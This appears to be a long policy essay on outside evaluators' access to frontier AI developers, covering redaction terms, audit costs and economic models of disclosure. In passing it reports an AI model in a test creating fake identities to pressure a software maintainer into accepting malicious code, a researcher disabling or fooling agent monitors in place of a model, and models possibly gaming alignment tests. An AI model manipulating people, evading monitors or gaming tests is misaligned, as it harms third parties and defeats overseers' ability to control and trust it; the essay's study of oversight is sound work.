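The part of the analysis that outsiders can follow best uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen in two periods:

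$$A = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025}}$$

METR's main estimate of $A$ was 1.9, so progress in the latest year roughly equaled two years of progress at the earlier pace. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

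If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, dividing by that earlier rate would exaggerate the acceleration. Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR offered two explanations: the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

Based on everything they had seen, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, the rate of progress had risen by 100 percent, and AI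 had contributed 80 percentage points of that increase.

METR used interviews to help interpret the figures. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments when coding an idea took a day or two, and that with AI's help they now tested many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People can prepare experiments much faster but still have to wait just as long for a training run.

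Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could list the kinds of material it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Mowshowitz, METR had observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. That may be the report's most important finding for anyone planning policy, but readers have to take it almost entirely on trust.

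Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and repeated the company's point about speeding up competitors. METR did not endorse that reasoning. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. But publication would have let outside experts debate those interpretations, which only METR and Anthropic can do now.

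Anthropic also withdrew METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had started the work but not reached a conclusion, so the withdrawal does not imply a bad result. METR did use its access to other non-public data for a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which disputed how the company had described the acceleration in August.

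### Which terms applied

These redactions came three weeks after Anthropic announced that METR's embedded team would face only narrow ones. METR began the assessment in August, a month before Amodei's pledge and two months before the October announcement, and finished it two weeks after that announcement. METR states that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from the report. That right is much broader than the one in the October terms, so the assessment almost certainly ran under an earlier agreement.

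In return, METR's own policy allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had used the right, and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. Without those two permissions, readers might have thought the published benchmark analysis was all the evidence.

The October terms might not have led to a fuller report. In the same announcement, Anthropic gave compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that it cannot share publicly, and much of what it removed in November concerned training. A right to narrow redactions could cover the same passages if "narrow" refers to the kind of information rather than the amount. The embedded team's first report on a commercially sensitive subject will be a better test.

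### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's pledge on 12 September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out these agreements. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, each within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

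Apollo Research is studying the broadest question, whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether the company would notice. Six of its staff will spend four months on it and publish two reports. In the first stage they will have access to selected models, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. They will also have the tools and computing power to run their own tests.

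OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact even the evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The rule for employees' statements is stricter. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot.

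EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that researchers from a group called Nightingale were concerned that OpenAI's limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can sample from versions of the model saved during the run, read transcripts, and check the records of OpenAI's monitors for signs that they missed something. METR chooses what to look for, but only within that run. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for another test of the monitors. In an earlier three-week exercise, listed in METR's *Updates*, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says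 it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

Transluce has published the most detailed terms. Its six-week pilot with OpenAI, due to start in early December, covers a handful of models, selected internal tests for misalignment, and a large number of old transcripts. OpenAI approves the individual staff members. Transluce can appeal disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

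At least one of the models Transluce can access is for internal use only, and the agreement forbids Transluce to publish results about such models. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was also internal. If Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Goodfire will use its analysis of model internals to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and will publish some of what it learns.

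Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but he concluded that the agreements fall short of what Altman had promised in September. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, whose terms are less demanding than Altman's promise.

The table covers the arrangements whose terms are at least partly public. Where it says "unclear", the public terms do not settle the matter.

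| Evaluator and developer | Date | What the evaluator sees | Who may publish | Who may redact | Who may end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers at OpenAI | Terms published November 2025 | Early versions of models, selected test results, sometimes raw chain of thought | Testers, with OpenAI's written approval | OpenAI | Unclear |
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | February to March 2026 | Best internal models with raw chain of thought, facts about internal use and monitoring | METR, without company approval | Each company, for any non-public information about itself | Each company, silently, until it approved information for the report |
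| METR at Anthropic, acceleration assessment | August to October 2026 | Training measurements, internal scores, forecasts, about 15 interviews | METR | Anthropic, for any non-public information | Unclear, but Anthropic could refuse requests and dropped one check |
| METR at Anthropic, embedded team | From October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, nearly as the in-house risk team sees them | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Anthropic, narrowly | Anthropic, since the access is voluntary |
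| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Announced November 2026 | Selected models, training data and records, flagged behaviour | Apollo Research | OpenAI, for confidential information | Runs for four months; early ending unclear |
| METR at OpenAI | Announced November 2026 | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR | OpenAI, for confidential information | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | From December 2026 | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected internal tests, transcripts | Transluce, on released models only | OpenAI, for non-public information | Runs for six weeks; early ending unclear |
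| Goodfire at OpenAI | Announced November 2026 | Model internals | Goodfire, in part | OpenAI, for confidential information | Unclear |

### What government institutes receive

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have had some of the better access to models before release. In 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that both were among its testers. Both have also examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety filters.

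The UK institute has also tested a model in a setup that an ordinary customer would not have had. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) explains that the July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5 ran with the model's cyber safeguards off and its internet access on. During the test, the model created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of harm outside the test.

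Much less is public about the conditions of access. OpenAI's November 2025 account lists its work with the two institutes separately from its third-party assessments, and the contract excerpts it published concern the third parties. They do not show whether a company can stop an institute from publishing a finding, or whether an institute can keep its access if their relationship worsens.

### Activations and weights

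Nearly all of this access has been to models' outputs or to company records. Raw chains of thought count as outputs because they are text the model writes. METR will sample from saved model versions at OpenAI, so it can see how behaviour changed over training, but only in what the models write. METR's acceleration assessment relied on records and interviews.

Goodfire is the only outside organisation publicly known to have an agreement to study the internals (in practice, the activations) of a closed frontier model. It will do this work inside OpenAI and mainly for OpenAI. METR's embedded team at Anthropic may be able to access activations through the company's internal tools, but this is unclear from the announced terms. No developer has announced giving an outside evaluator a copy of a closed frontier model's weights, though OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss to the public.

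Anthropic's researchers got a different picture of Sonnet 4.5 when they suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, but outsiders still have almost no access to the methods they used. Apollo's agreement gives it tools for independent testing at OpenAI, and it would be a real advance if those tools included steering.

### Developers that have announced nothing comparable

Google and Meta joined METR's pilot, but neither appears to have announced embedded evaluators since. METR names only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in piloting risk assessments. Microsoft, Elon Musk's xAI and the Emirati company G42 are not among them, although METR included all three in its February 2025 list of companies with published safety policies. The list of partners covers only METR's own work, so a company could have a private arrangement with someone else, but none of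 the three appears to have announced anything like the terms at Anthropic or OpenAI.

No Chinese developer is on either list, and none appears to have made a comparable announcement, though Chinese models are strong enough to matter. DeepSeek put its V4 model only three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

Chinese companies do publish the weights of many of their best models, however. Anyone with enough hardware can read such a model's activations, fine-tune it or steer it, without signing a contract or showing a draft to the developer. In that respect outsiders can examine a released Chinese model more thoroughly than METR could examine Anthropic's unreleased ones. But they cannot see what went into the Chinese model's training, what the developer found in its own tests, or which stronger models the company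 is using internally.

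## What does each side gain from deep access, and what does it pay?

Some developers have given evaluators access to their records and models although no law required it, while others have not. Those that did presumably expected to gain more than they would lose.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, described its members' approach in a 2025 report on third-party assessments. Brundage and colleagues argued for full audits in January 2026. Neither is neutral, because the Forum represents the companies that outsiders would examine, and Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would do some of the examining.

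### What the developer gains

Outsiders can check a developer's own tests, run tests of their own design, or supply expertise that the company lacks. The Frontier Model Forum reports that repeating a developer's tests often reveals subtle problems, such as mistakes in the code, biased scoring, or results that change when someone rewords a prompt slightly. Reviewing the design of tests helps most while the company still has time to change them. Outside expertise is especially useful in classified fields, where the company may have neither the data nor the specialists.

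Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders are less exposed to pressures inside the company. Close colleagues may stop voicing doubts, and a safety team may feel pushed to approve a model in time for its launch. The British and American government institutes have found safety problems in pre-release tests that developers then fixed. A company that expects an outside review may also work harder on its safeguards.

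Deep access lets evaluators find faults in the company as well as in the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, so Anthropic learned about the weakness from someone who had no wish to exploit it. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR concluded that current models would find doing the same very hard.

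More access can also help the developer by reducing false alarms. An evaluator who misunderstands a test may overstate how dangerous a model is. Charnock and colleagues expect this to happen less often when evaluators have the time and background information to repeat and improve their tests.

Credibility is harder to value. A hospital or bank that wants to use a frontier model cannot easily judge the developer's safety claims. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to spare each customer a separate investigation and to help audited companies win government contracts. They also expect audits to help insurers, some of whom now exclude AI-related harm from their policies because they know too little about the risk. An insurer could offer better terms to businesses that build on an audited model, giving those businesses a reason to prefer it.

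AI companies also expect audits to help them in court. A company that causes harm may have to show that it took reasonable care, and nobody has settled what that means for frontier AI. A record of independent assessment could show that the company followed recognised practice before anything went wrong. But the record could help the other side if the auditor warned of a danger and the company launched the model anyway.

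The Frontier Model Forum claims much less. It expects assessments to help build confidence in safety claims "in appropriate contexts", and it doesn't mention insurers or courts. Its members may doubt that either provides any benefit yet. Brundage and colleagues mostly describe what a mature audit market would provide, so a developer deciding this year whether to grant deep access has to give less weight to benefits that depend on insurers and judges who have not yet acted.

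Deep access offers a developer one immediate benefit, which is some credit for openness without having to publish sensitive information. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can read that material and publish a judgement of it.

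### What the developer pays

The largest downside for developers is probably the risk of a leak. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model themselves, and a developer can't take back a training method once a rival has learned it. Smaller disclosures matter too. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal facts about a model's size and design, and that knowing a safety filter's weaknesses would help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and only after they show that they can protect it.

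There is little public evidence about how often evaluators leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models and ran up a large bill with it. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. A developer could find METR's openness somewhat reassuring but still be concerned that the May attackers were looking for internal data.

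Some leaks would be illegal as well as expensive. Privacy law restricts who may see certain training data, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from certain technical information, as Brundage and colleagues point out. A company working with an international evaluator may need lawyers to determine which of the evaluator's staff can have access to what.

Brundage and colleagues also estimate what audits cost, though their estimates are very uncertain. They suggest \$300,000 to \$600,000 for a limited audit that takes weeks or a few months and relies heavily on the company's own statements. A more thorough audit, based mostly on direct evidence, might cost \$1 million or more. Continuous access with specialised technical checks could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so money alone is unlikely to stop a leading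 developer from granting access.

Deep access also takes staff time, which may be scarce. Someone has to set up secure access, find documents, answer questions and supervise the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may have few people who know how to do this, and that those people may already be busy. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation. They add that a long evaluation can interfere with a model's release date, which matters more when a rival is about to launch.

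The Frontier Model Forum lists time, computing power and exposed intellectual property among the drawbacks of deep access, and complains of a shortage of qualified assessors. It does not mention delayed releases or damaging findings. Companies would find these awkward to list, because they would be admitting that they sometimes prefer not to know about problems, or prefer that others not know. These concerns could still strongly influence how much access executives allow.

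A damaging finding can also be useful to the company that suffers it. METR's May 2026 criticism of Anthropic's risk report was public and unwelcome, but METR also expected Anthropic to revise the report along the lines set out in its updated review. The criticism hurt Anthropic's reputation but gave it a better argument. If a company loses sales because a finding correctly shows that its product is unsafe, the customers who avoid the product benefit.

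### What the evaluator gains

Access gives an evaluator evidence it could not produce itself. When METR assessed four companies in early 2026, it learned enough about the design of each company's best model to establish that none could do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it down. METR relied partly on this when it concluded that monitoring the models' written reasoning was likely to work. The depth and breadth of its access also let METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects.

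An evaluator with access has more influence because the company has to respond to its criticisms. Access may also improve the evaluator's reputation. METR's progress report to its donors mentions a profile in *The New York Times*, generous support and several strong hires. Access to the four companies can explain only part of that, since the profile came out a month before METR published the results.

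### What the evaluator pays

METR's website lists 25 technical staff, and six METR employees now have access at Anthropic alone. People who spend months studying one company cannot use that time to study another or to do the research that future assessments will depend on. METR (2025) told donors that each of its main lines of work, including company risk assessments, could use about \$5 million in 2026. Reaching an agreement also takes specialist help. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring and negotiating the pilot with the four companies.

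Outsiders also have to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model may see what it writes, and colleagues are supposed to use the codename even when they both know which company made the model. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. They also learn to avoid less obvious leaks, such as naming a company in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room display, or betting on a prediction market. Even saying that METR does not have access to one model can leak information, because staying silent about another may then suggest that METR has access to it.

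These rules also limit what METR's staff can say publicly. Staff may compare published results, but outside official communications they should avoid saying that no company has anything close to a certain ability. The people best placed to correct a mistaken public belief about frontier models may therefore be unable to do so. Evaluators without access can speculate freely, though with less information.

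Evaluators also take on legal risk. Brundage and colleagues worry that a company might sue an auditor over honest findings that turned customers away or lowered its share price. Auditors usually have far less money than developers, so they might decline to examine the most dangerous systems, where outside scrutiny is most valuable.

Finally, an evaluator lends the developer its reputation. Financial auditors have long struggled with what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap", in which the public tends to think an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. A limited AI audit might test a model for three weeks through an ordinary interface and find no evidence that it can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. Many readers will remember only that the model passed, even though the audit could easily have missed an ability that takes more skill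 to draw out and did not cover models the company had not released.

Gyges criticised METR more harshly in September 2026, arguing that it had neither the independence nor the staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR does refuse funding from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers, which addresses the most obvious financial conflicts. Friendships are harder to regulate, and disclosing them mainly helps readers decide how much to discount the findings.

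Even a fully independent evaluator might promise too much. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when the science can't yet support those terms. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but AI companies rarely make standard safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. An evaluator can therefore do careful work that still doesn't justify the reassurance people take from its involvement. If a disaster follows, the evaluator will lose much of its credibility, but the people who relied on it may suffer greater harm.

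### A simple model

Let $b$ be the developer's gain from granting access and $c$ its cost. Let $e$ be the gain to everyone else, including the evaluator, customers and the public, after subtracting any harm that access does to them. Access is worthwhile overall when

$$b + e > c$$

but the developer agrees only when

$$b \geq c$$

When $c$ is larger than $b$ but smaller than $b + e$, the developer refuses access that would do more good than harm.

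Here is an invented example. Suppose that access is worth 3 to the developer and 10 to everyone else. There is a 1 percent chance of a leak that would cost the developer 300, and the developer also spends 1 on staff time and loses 1 through delay:

$$c = 0.01 \times 300 + 1 + 1 = 5$$

Access would create a surplus of $3 + 10 - 5 = 8$. But the developer would pay 5 and gain only 3, so it refuses. It would agree if its costs fell or its gains rose by at least 2. Better safeguards could save it 2 by cutting the chance of a leak to a third of a percent, or customers could reward it with 2 more in sales.

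The result depends heavily on the chance of a leak. If the other figures stay fixed, the developer agrees to access when that chance is at most about 0.33 percent. Above about 3.7 percent, access is a net loss for everyone combined, and the developer is right to refuse. Between those figures, refusing benefits the developer but leaves everyone combined worse off. Two people who accept every other number in the example could still disagree about whether a company that refuses is being selfish or sensible, because they estimate the chance of a leak differently.

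The example also treats a 1 percent chance of losing 300 as no worse than a certain loss of 3. A company that might not survive losing 300 would probably be more cautious, so its effective cost would be higher than 5.

Charnock and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires. In the model, volunteering suggests that $b$ was at least $c$ for the access a company granted. But it shows little about the deeper access the company withheld, where a leak and an embarrassing discovery are both more likely.

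### Why the evaluator cannot simply pay the difference

In the example, the people who gain 10 could give the developer 2 and still be 8 better off. But the evaluator receives only a small part of the 10. Most of it goes to people who would be safer whether or not they contributed, so each has a reason to let others pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

An evaluator that paid for access would have to use its own budget. METR's income comes mainly from donations, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office, and AI companies currently give it substantial free use of their models. If it paid for access, money donated to support scrutiny of AI companies would go to those companies, and developers that now grant access for free would probably start to charge.

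Commercial auditors expect the developer to pay them. This payment adds to $c$ and may make the auditors lenient. Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other industries treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees as a possible threat to the firm's independence. There are so few frontier developers that an auditor specialising in them could hardly stay below that threshold.

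An evaluator can instead offer concessions, such as accepting a narrower scope or giving the developer a broader right to redact. Suppose broad redactions lower the developer's cost from 5 to 3, and it agrees to give access. If they also halve the gain to everyone else, the surplus falls from 8 to 5. That is better than no access, but the public learns less. METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic looks like such a bargain. METR found it hard even to describe some of the redacted evidence without disclosing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

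### The missing numbers

Nobody appears to have measured $b$, $c$ or $e$ for a real arrangement. The chance of a leak is hard to estimate even if none has been observed. If evaluators complete $n$ similar projects without a leak, the leak rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 percent confidence. It would take about 300 projects without a leak to rule out a rate above 1 percent, and about 900 to rule out a rate above one-third of a percent, the level at which the developer in the example agrees. There have been far fewer deep-access projects than that, and some leaks would never be detected, such as when an evaluator half remembers an idea and repeats it at another company.

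The size of the loss is just as uncertain. The value of a stolen training method depends on how soon rivals would have discovered it anyway. Developers can estimate what a week's delay costs them, but they do not publish the figure, and their own safety tests may cause part of that delay.

The value of outsiders' findings depends on which faults the company's own staff would have found in time. Developers could measure this fairly cheaply by giving a third party a sealed list of known problems before an evaluation and comparing it with the evaluator's findings afterwards. Once enough audited models exist, insurers and large customers could also disclose how much better their terms are for those models.

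The gain to everyone else, $e$, is even harder to estimate. An early warning could be worth more than all the other quantities combined if it prevents a catastrophe, but it has little value if no one acts on it. A report that wrongly reassures the public could make $e$ negative.

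## Why do developers not open up simply to prove that they are safe?

Frontier developers have mostly not tried to prove that they are safe by letting outsiders check, even though doing so seems an easy way for a developer that trusts its own safety work to profit from it. Outside checks could win over cautious customers and make them suspect that silent rivals have something to hide. Economists worked out a version of this argument in the early 1980s. In its strongest form, it implies that laws and campaigns are unnecessary, because every firm with something decent to show will eventually show it.

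### How silence should unravel

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the argument independently. Suppose each developer's safety is a number between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. Buyers cannot see the number, so they pay whatever they expect it to be. If every developer stays silent, each earns 5. Any developer above 5 can therefore earn more by proving its score. Once those developers do, buyers know that the silent ones are between 0 and 5 and pay them 2.5. Developers above 2.5 then have a reason to prove their scores too, which lowers the payment to those still silent to 1.25, and the process repeats down the scale.

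More generally, let $x$ be a developer's safety and $P$ the price that buyers pay a silent developer. $P$ has to equal the average safety of the developers who prefer silence:

$$P = \mathbb{E}[x \mid x \leq P]$$

But the average of scores ranging up to $P$ is lower than $P$, unless $P$ is the lowest possible score. So buyers end up paying nothing for a product whose developer stays silent, and every developer except the least safe has a reason to disclose its score. This is usually called the "unraveling" argument (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Silence is Safest*, 2018). Hotz and Xiao point out that it suggests worries about badly informed consumers are needless.

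The argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. Proof costs the developer nothing.
2. Developers can stay silent, but they cannot fake proof.
3. Buyers know that every developer has evidence it could show.
4. Buyers understand the evidence and agree on which results are good.
5. Buyers will pay for all the safety a developer provides.
6. Each developer knows its own result before deciding whether to reveal it.

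Even in markets for much simpler things than AI, good businesses do not always choose to reveal their quality. *Incomplete Disclosure* (2018) is a study of restaurants in Arizona that could choose whether to post their hygiene grades online. Many did not, and among those with an A, the better restaurants were less likely to post than the weaker ones. American hospitals opposed a 2000 proposal to make them report all serious medical errors, which suggests that the good hospitals were not keen to reveal their records.

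### The price of proof

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, showed that a cost of disclosure stops the unravelling partway. Let the cost be $c$. A developer at safety $t$ now keeps $t - c$ if it proves its score. If everyone below $t$ stays silent, buyers pay each of them the group's average, $t/2$. The developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

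$$t - c = \frac{t}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = 2c$$

If proving safety costs 2, only developers that score above 4 disclose, and the other 40 percent stay silent. If it costs 4, only those above 8 disclose and 80 percent stay silent. At a cost of 5 or more, nobody discloses. A developer that scores 7 is safer than most, but when proof costs 4, it would keep only 3 by proving its score, and it gets 4 by staying silent.

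Silence is therefore weaker evidence of danger when proof is expensive. At a cost of 4, the silent developers range from 0 to 8. A company with no embedded evaluators may be hiding something, but it would be much more suspicious if it refused to publish a benchmark score that costs little to produce.

Verrecchia was thinking mainly of information that competitors could use, which frontier developers also say they worry about. Deep access exposes far more of this information than a published test result does. Unravelling, in which developers disclose because silence looks like bad news, should therefore work fairly well for evidence that reveals little to competitors and stop early for evidence that reveals a lot. That is roughly what has happened. Leading developers routinely publish system cards with pages of test scores, while very few let outsiders read their training records.

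Jovanovic's less familiar conclusion is that a market can produce too much disclosure. In the example, buyers pay 5 on average however much developers disclose. Disclosure only moves money from less safe developers to safer ones, and the money spent on proof is lost. This would be a good argument against deep access if access only helped companies compete for customers. The argument is much weaker when evaluators find faults that someone then repairs, or give governments a warning they can act on.

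### Evidence that may not exist

Buyers can hold silence against a developer only if they think it has something to be silent about. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped that assumption. Suppose proof is free again, but each developer has evidence only with probability $q$. A silent developer may have a bad result, or it may have no result at all, in which case its expected safety is still 5. Buyers pay the average over both groups, and a developer with evidence hides it when its score is below that price:

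$$t = \frac{5(1-q) + q\cdot\frac{t}{10}\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-q) + q\cdot\frac{t}{10}}$$

If half of developers have evidence, $t$ is about 4.1, so 41 percent of the developers that know their scores hide them. Even if 90 percent have evidence, nearly a quarter of those developers hide it. Outsiders can't tell the developers that hide their scores from those that never ran the test.

Outsiders know that a frontier developer has test results, but they often don't know which ones, or even which models the company has. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which the company has no plans to ship. Before August, outsiders could not have held Anthropic's silence about Model 2 against it, because they didn't know the model existed. Companies that could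 leave METR's four-company pilot without anyone knowing were protected in the same way.

The same risk report disclosed that Anthropic's classifiers, which are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, did not run on its contractors' 133 million chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Publishing this failure may still have improved the company's reputation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, and had not expected Anthropic to tell the public about all of them. As the unravelling argument predicts, a reader like that thinks better of a company that discloses bad news, because he would have suspected something worse if it had stayed silent. But Mowshowitz added the condition that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it", and readers of the report have no way to check that.

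An evaluator's right to disclose that a company has removed material partly solves this problem. When METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence from its assessment of research acceleration, readers learned that the evidence existed, which removed Dye's reason for tolerating silence. Verrecchia's reason still applied. Readers did not have to assume the worst about the evidence, because a company with good results and a company with bad ones would both want to keep training methods from rivals.

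### Who reads the evidence, and who gets hurt

Unlike a restaurant's hygiene grade, which is a single letter, a frontier developer's safety evidence can run to hundreds of pages, and even specialists often disagree about what it means. Cotra finds companies' safety claims too vague to check and complains that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about loss of control. Developers do report scores on alignment tests, but she notes that outsiders can hardly tell whether a good score means that the model is well behaved or that training has taught it to game the test. If buyers cannot tell which developer is safer, the safer one gains little by opening up.

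Even a careful reader can miss an error in the data. When METR reviewed the research-automation section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. A developer can therefore be right about its own safety and still fail to prove it, so a safe developer cannot count on gaining from openness.

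Readers of a company's disclosures may also want different things. Silence can be the safest choice for firms that are unsure what their audience prefers, according to research described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. For example, an investor may welcome the news that a company's models are speeding up the development of better ones, while a regulator may see a reason to intervene. The company therefore cannot count on either silence or disclosure to please everyone.

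Even buyers who understand the evidence perfectly may not pay for all of the safety it demonstrates. A bank cares whether a model leaks its customers' data. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is harder to turn against somebody else's hospital. Let buyers value only a share $k$ of a developer's safety. The developer at the threshold then satisfies

$$kt - c = \frac{kt}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{2c}{k}$$

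With a cost of 2 and buyers who value half of the safety on offer, the threshold is 8, so 80 percent of developers do not disclose. That is the same share as with a cost of 4 and buyers who value all of it. If buyers value 40 percent or less, nobody discloses. Buyers' undervaluing of safety is probably the most serious problem for the kinds of danger that deep access is best at investigating, because a model that escapes its developer's control could hurt a great many people, most of whom never bought anything from the company.

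### Agreeing to a search

In all of these examples, each developer with evidence already knows its score, as does a company that publishes a finished test. But a company that lets in an evaluator for three months agrees to the search before anyone knows what the evaluator will find.

A developer that knows no more than buyers do about how safe its model is has no commercial incentive to prove it, however safe the model may turn out to be. Suppose that buyers expect its safety to be 5 and pay a price equal to the safety they expect. If the developer lets in an evaluator who will publish any result, the result could be above or below 5, so the expected price is still 5, minus the cost of access. Without the evaluator, the developer gets 5 and avoids that cost.

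A developer with private reasons for confidence has more reason to open up. If it expects the evaluator to find an 8 where buyers expect a 5, it expects to gain 3, minus the cost of hosting the evaluator. Willingness to host one should therefore tell outsiders something, but mostly that the developer is confident. A confident developer can still be badly wrong about safety, because companies are still discovering what their models do. The small chance of a terrible finding may also deter even a confident developer, since one that delays a launch or brings in a regulator can cost more than a clean report earns.

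Developers also have a reason not to investigate on their own. In a preliminary note of June 2025, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, METR argued for more disclosure, including about models the public never gets to use. But according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR also accepted that disclosure could push developers to avoid discovering risks.

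In Dye's example, if half of developers hold evidence and everyone is free to hide it, a silent developer earns about 4.1. A developer that runs the test can publish a good score and hide a bad one, so it earns about 5.9 on average. Testing therefore brings in about 1.7 in extra sales. If developers had to publish whatever they found, buyers could assume that a silent developer had not tested, and they would pay it 5. A developer that tested and published would also earn 5 on average. Testing would then add nothing to sales, and since tests cost money, a developer that cared only about sales would stop running them.

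A rule that requires developers to publish findings without also requiring them to investigate could therefore leave the public knowing less. Letting developers withhold findings is not obviously better, because they will hide the bad ones. METR's note suggested a compromise in which disclosure is tiered, so that a company might share some findings only with government bodies, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. Confidential sharing makes a bad finding less damaging to the developer, so it should discourage testing less than mandatory publication would, but it also gives customers less evidence on which to reward safe developers.

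Companies do have reasons to look for faults. An undiscovered fault can still ruin a product, and most safety researchers presumably want to know about it. Anthropic evidently went looking for the gap in its bioweapon filters, or at least did not ignore it. The incentive not to look probably works more through small choices about which tests to fund and how far to pursue an odd result than through anyone deciding to stay ignorant. An embedded evaluator makes some of those choices in the company's place, which is much of the evaluator's value but also a good reason for a nervous executive to refuse one.

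### What others can do with a written finding

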